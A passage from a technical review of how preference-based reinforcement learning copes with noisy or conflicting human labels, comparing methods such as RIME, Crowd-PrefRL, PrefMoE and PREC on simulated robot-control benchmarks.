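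*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), however, argues that the labelling instructions in these datasets closely match the task reward functions. For example, the hopper's reward favours speed and stability, which labellers were also told to look for. This is a fair point about the goals, but people can still weigh a near-fall differently from a reward function.

*Crowd-PrefRL* cites a human error range of 12% to 37%, which comes from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). In that study, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk watched pairs of videos of an AI agent playing Atari games and chose the better performance. Measured against the game score, their labels were wrong 12% of the time for Breakout and 37% for Beam Rider. The cited range leaves out Enduro, where 41% of the labels were wrong.

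These figures are for majority votes of six answers per pair, so individual workers were probably less accurate. If every worker were equally likely to err on every pair, independently of the others, a majority that is wrong 12% of the time would imply workers who are wrong about a third of the time. In reality some pairs are harder than others and the workers' errors cluster there, so the individual rate for Breakout is probably lower than that, but still above 12%. Brown and colleagues considered their labels a worst case, since some workers may have clicked at random. (With better quality control the picture can be very different: *Uni-RLHF* (2024) reports 98% agreement between crowd workers and experts after checks and filtering.)

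The Atari results also show that the share of wrong labels alone does not predict how much they harm training. With 37% wrong labels on Beam Rider, the agent scored 3,457, well above the 1,332 of the best game in the training videos. With 41% wrong labels on Enduro, the agent learned nothing.

*Crowd-PrefRL* chose its simulated annotators' parameters so that most of them would be wrong 15% to 40% of the time. It uses the same formula as Xue and colleagues, with β as low as 0.1 but γ never below 0.98. Both crowds have flip rates of up to 20%, so they differ mainly in how random and how short-sighted the annotators are. Neither paper set its ranges by fitting the formula to people's answers.

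Human labels and the task reward disagree most in Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robotic hand. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* that the labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one pen-manipulation dataset and 55% in another. They treat this as noise and say it limited their method's performance.

Noise doesn't easily explain a rate above one half. Someone who answers at random contradicts the reward 50% of the time, so careless mistakes can bring the rate up to that level but not past it. Chance might account for some of the excess, because preference datasets of this kind contain only 100 to 500 comparisons. Otherwise the labellers must have consistently preferred something that the task reward doesn't measure, such as a steady grip or a natural-looking movement. The treatment of ties may also matter, because the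 Adroit reward is sparse and many pairs of short clips could have the same total. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they counted those pairs.

Agents trained on these labels did surprisingly well. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports scores of 76 and 75 on the two pen datasets, whereas two standard algorithms with access to the true reward scored between 42 and 54. Yang and colleagues' method reached 70 and 89. If most of the labels were mistakes, they should have led agents away from the task. Yang and colleagues found that every preference-based method they tested on a four-legged robot performed worse as the share of flipped labels approached 50%.

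This does not prove that the labels were good. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* attributes its lead to the hand's 24-dimensional action space, which may be too large for the standard algorithms to handle well. The recordings also include human demonstrations, so an agent might score well by staying close to them, almost regardless of the labels. Yang and colleagues avoided the wider benchmark that includes Adroit for their main tests because they were concerned that offline agents can do well there even with the wrong reward. Training the same agents on shuffled labels would help to show how much the original labels contributed. Similar scores would mean they contributed little, while much lower scores would mean they were informative even though most of them contradict the task reward, and it would then be wrong to call the 55% to 60% an error rate.

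## Other ways to handle conflicting labels, and how the method compares

### Filtering and reversing labels

RLDHP trains on every label and relies on the reward model being robust to the wrong ones. RIME, by Cheng and colleagues, also builds on PEBBLE but tries to find and remove the wrong labels. At each training step, it computes the loss for each stored label. For a clear preference, this is −ln p, where p is the probability the reward model gives to the label. RIME keeps the label if the loss is below a lower threshold, reverses it if the loss exceeds 3 ln 10 (about 6.9, which means p is below 0.001), and drops it otherwise.

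The lower threshold changes during training:

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \tfrac{\rho}{2} + \beta s$$

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels trusted at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives each one a probability of at least e^(−ρ). The same label reversed would get at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss would be at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2. At ρ = 0.1 this is 2.35, so any label the model gives a probability below 9.5% is suspect. The βs term adds tolerance because a correct label on unfamiliar behaviour can also have a large loss. With s = 0.5, the cut-off starts at 2.1% and rises to 5.8% as β falls to 1.

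RIME can't use an untrained reward model to filter labels, so it first trains the model to predict the exploration bonus that PEBBLE uses before labelling starts. On Walker with 30% wrong labels, this warm start alone raised the score from 431 to 483, the filter alone raised it to 457, and the two together raised it to 741.

Averaged over five error rates up to 30%, RIME scored 838 on Walker against PEBBLE's 692, and succeeded 86% of the time on Button Press against 50%. It also did better on Quadruped, Sweep Into and Hammer, but not on Cheetah (602 against 605). Cheng and colleagues compared it with simpler remedies at a 30% error rate:

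| Method | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button Press (%) | Hammer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28 | 4 |
| PEBBLE without the worst-fitting labels | 572 | 295 | 74 | 38 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80 | 59 |

Label smoothing again barely helped, which is unsurprising because it softens right and wrong labels equally. Dropping the labels with the largest losses recovered much of the lost performance. But that method dropped at most 30% of labels, which matched the true error rate, and a developer using real crowd labels wouldn't know that rate.

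The trial with five students is more encouraging than the simulations. With only 100 labels, nearly 40% of which disagreed with the experts' reward, RIME trained an agent to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Many of the errors may have been on pairs that the experts' reward scores almost equally, where a wrong label does little harm. However, the trial covered only one task and one small group of labellers.

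Cheng and colleagues, who developed the rival method RIME, estimate in passing that RLDHP needed about 100 times as many labels as their own experiments, but they did not run RLDHP and show no calculation. RIME used 500 to 4,000 labels in locomotion and 10,000 to 80,000 on the robot arm, so the estimate implies at least 50,000 for locomotion and at least a million for the arm. At 256 pairs per session, 50,000 labels would take about 195 sessions. Xue and colleagues do not report the totals needed to check the estimate. Even if it is right, the number of labels can't fully explain RLDHP's results, because plain PEBBLE presumably had just as many in the same experiments and still did badly.

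RIME's main weakness is errors that follow a pattern. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated annotators whose mistakes depend on the behaviour they see, such as confusing two similar segments. RIME's performance dropped significantly in some of these settings, and algorithms without any filter outperformed it in most. The reward model can learn consistent mistakes, and the wrong labels then have small losses. A wrong label on a close pair is also hard to catch, because its loss is only 0.80 if the model gives it a 45% chance.

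The filter can handle some patterns of labeling error. RIME handled short-sighted annotators well in Cheng and colleagues' tests, scoring 952 on Walker against PEBBLE's 763. Li and colleagues found that, on Walker, RIME coped better with errors linked to joint torques than with random ones.

Filtering labels is a worse idea when annotators actually have different preferences. Suppose eight of ten users prefer an energy-efficient walk and RIME begins to drop the other two users' labels. The remaining labels agree, so the model predicts a wider gap between the two walks, and the probability it assigns to the minority's answers could fall below 0.001. RIME would then reverse those labels and count the two users as preferring the walk they dislike.

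*Similarity as Reward Alignment* learns one representation of all the preferred segments instead of judging each label, and rewards behaviour for resembling that representation. A few wrongly preferred segments therefore have little influence. On one hopper dataset, its score fell from 85 to 83 as the label error rate rose from 0 to 20%, while Preference Transformer's fell from 74 to 50. However, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* works offline and assumes a single shared criterion for each task.

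### Weighing the annotators

If each label is stored with the identity of the person who gave it, a method can look for unreliable people instead of implausible answers. *Crowd-PrefRL* collects a label from every member of a crowd for every pair and combines the labels in a weighted vote. The weights are based on how often the members agree with each other, so the method doesn't need known correct answers.

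Code each answer as +1 or −1, and suppose that both answers are correct equally often and that annotators err independently. If annotator i is right with probability pᵢ, the covariance between two annotators' answers is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j) = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

If two annotators are right 90% and 80% of the time, their covariance is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the second is right only 60% of the time, it is 0.16. Each covariance is a product of two annotators' reliabilities, so the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix estimates every annotator's reliability, up to a common scale. The program uses the eigenvector's entries as voting weights.

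In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, the weighted vote produced fewer wrong labels than a simple majority about 90% of the time. The gain was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points, and was larger when some annotators were much better than others. With a 15-person crowd chosen because the gain was about 4 points, agents trained on the weighted labels outperformed those trained on majority labels in all three locomotion tasks. With a crowd where the two votes were about equally accurate, the difference in the agents' performance was small.

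This requires annotator identities and repeated labels, neither of which RLDHP needs. If 15 annotators each label all 256 pairs in a session, they give 3,840 answers. *Crowd-PrefRL* compares ways of combining these answers, but doesn't test whether using the same number of answers to label 15 times as many pairs once each would work better.

The weights can also reveal disagreement. In one simulation, 11 people wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of zero. With 150 people, a clustering algorithm found the two groups without being told how many there were, and taking a separate vote within each gave error rates of about 0% and 1%. Once the agent learned to run and jump well at the same time, both groups preferred the same segments and the split disappeared. Unless the program separates the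 groups, a negative weight counts a jumper's vote for one segment as a vote for the other.

Repeated labels are not always necessary. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value αₖ for each annotator together with a shared reward:

$$P_k[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k\,(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^0))}}$$

A trust value near zero means the program ignores the annotator, and a negative value means it reverses the annotator's answers. Reversing the reward and every trust value together gives the same predictions, so it's impossible to tell from the labels alone which version is right. The method therefore assumes that reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones. When they did, it found the right version in about 99% of synthetic settings, and with adversarial annotators it outperformed PEBBLE and RIME on four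 control tasks. It also can't tell an adversary from someone who sincerely and consistently wants the opposite of the majority.

### Several criteria in one reward model

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four reward models, called experts, and a small network that sets each expert's weight for a given segment. The experts share the layers that process the segment's states and actions over time. An extra term in the loss stops one expert from taking all the weight. The method does not need annotator identities.

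Yuan and colleagues tested PrefMoE offline on real labels from 100 annotators in the Uni-RLHF collection. Across six locomotion datasets, PrefMoE averaged 84.3, against 67.3 for an offline version of RIME. PrefMoE bases rewards on a whole stretch of behaviour, whereas RIME scores each step separately. PrefMMT, a single model that also uses the sequence, averaged 77.4, so about 10 of the 17 points probably come from that difference. Using two experts instead of one added 4.2 points, and using four added another 2.7. More experts also mean more parameters, and Yuan and colleagues describe no test against an equally large single model.

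Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of labelled pairs the same. PrefMoE's score hardly changed, while PrefMMT's fell sharply. The two were about equal with 10 annotators, but PrefMoE led by about 7 points with 100. Xue and colleagues had found that RLDHP's advantage over PEBBLE grew with the number of simulated annotators. Yuan and colleagues' test is the closest counterpart with real labels, and it makes that finding more plausible because a larger crowd again hurt an ordinary reward model more than one designed for conflicting labels. But PrefMoE is a very different method from RLDHP, which the test did not include.

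It is less clear what the larger crowd changed. Yuan and colleagues attribute the result to annotators having different criteria, but a larger crowd may also contain more careless annotators. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives their view some support. It found that none of the single-annotator methods it tested predicted Uni-RLHF's crowd labels well, and it suggests that the crowd had several distinct sets of preferences. But Uni-RLHF's crowd workers agreed almost perfectly with experts, which leaves little room for disagreement of any kind.

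PrefMoE can't fully represent disagreement between annotators, because its experts' weights depend on the segment and not on who labelled it. If two annotators give opposite answers about the same pair, the model makes one prediction for both, and the result is one reward and one policy for everybody. The model can learn that stability matters more in some situations and speed in others, but not that one person cares about stability and another about speed.

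The advantage was also smaller outside locomotion. On five robot-arm tasks with labels from 10 annotators, PrefMoE averaged 74.6% success and PrefMMT averaged 73.4%, with PrefMMT doing better at opening a door. When Yuan and colleagues flipped an extra 30% of the locomotion labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score and PrefMMT kept 74%. RIME lost the least per flipped label, as expected of a filter for random errors, but it still scored well below PrefMoE because it started much lower.

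### Separate policies for groups of users

The remaining option is to stop looking for one reward. Kim and colleagues propose PREC, which sorts users into groups and trains a policy for each:

1. A network learns from everyone's recorded behaviour to predict how the state changes after an action. This step uses no labels, so wrong labels can't affect it.
2. The program adds one reward decoder per group and assigns each user to the decoder that best explains that user's labels.
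3. Each decoder trains on its own group's labels. Other users' labels count for 5% as much, which keeps small groups from overfitting.
4. After eight rounds of reassigning users and retraining decoders, the program trains one policy per group.

The developer chooses the number of groups. Kim and colleagues want to keep it small because a company may have to validate every policy before selling the robot.

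Kim and colleagues compared PREC with RLDHP on four locomotion tasks, with and without added labelling errors. They used 30 simulated users who each weighted three goals differently. Each user labelled only 50 or 100 single segments as good or bad, according to their weighted score. Kim and colleagues scored each policy by the goals of the users it served, and reported the mean over all users, the mean of the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean.

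RLDHP tended to do better than plain pooling, which trains one ordinary reward model on everybody's labels, but it did worse than PREC. Kim and colleagues graph these results without giving RLDHP's scores, so it is hard to say how large either difference was.

Pooling is a fairer comparison for RLDHP than PREC is, because RLDHP and pooling each produce one policy. PREC produces up to five, which can satisfy users who want different gaits better than any single policy can. PREC also has a pretrained encoder, without which average user satisfaction on the hopper task fell from 0.77 to 0.64. RLDHP kept its own encoder, so its shortfall against PREC does not come entirely from ignoring the differences between users.

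Kim and colleagues had to change RLDHP considerably. They kept its constraint and ensemble but trained the reward model offline on a fixed set of good/bad labels, and trained the policy afterwards. The reward therefore never changes while the agent learns, so the test leaves out the problem that Xue and colleagues designed RLDHP to solve. If RLDHP still beats pooling, this is more likely because its constraint or ensemble reduces overfitting to a small number of labels.

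The good/bad labels also change the strength of the constraint. Each label now covers one 50-step segment instead of two. This halves, from 100 to 50, the value of φ above which the published loss favours a reward model whose output doesn't depend on its input. Kim and colleagues may have adjusted φ or scaled the KL term differently, but they don't report φ, so a poorly tuned constraint could explain some of the gap to PREC. Their results are reasonable evidence about RLDHP's components in an offline setting, but weak evidence about the original algorithm.

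In a further experiment on the hopper task, raising the number of labels per user from 100 to 500 made the pooled policy much worse for the least satisfied users. More labels should have reduced the effect of random errors, so the decline seems to reflect real disagreement between users. Training a separate reward model for each user worked poorly with 10 to 50 labels but gave the best average satisfaction with 500. PREC's advantage is therefore greatest when each user gives few labels. It still requires the developer to know which user gave each label.

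Xue and colleagues describe their work as "orthogonal" to methods that capture different intentions, because they are concerned with unstable rewards and policy collapse. PREC's results partly support this distinction. RLDHP improved on pooling but did not make up for serving everyone with one policy, so stabilising the reward does not remove the need to separate users who want different things.

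If the two approaches are orthogonal in the stronger sense, combining them should give the benefits of both. Using RLDHP's reward model within each PREC group would test this, but Kim and colleagues did not try it. The benefits might overlap, because grouping similar users already helps average out mistakes by giving each reward model more labels.
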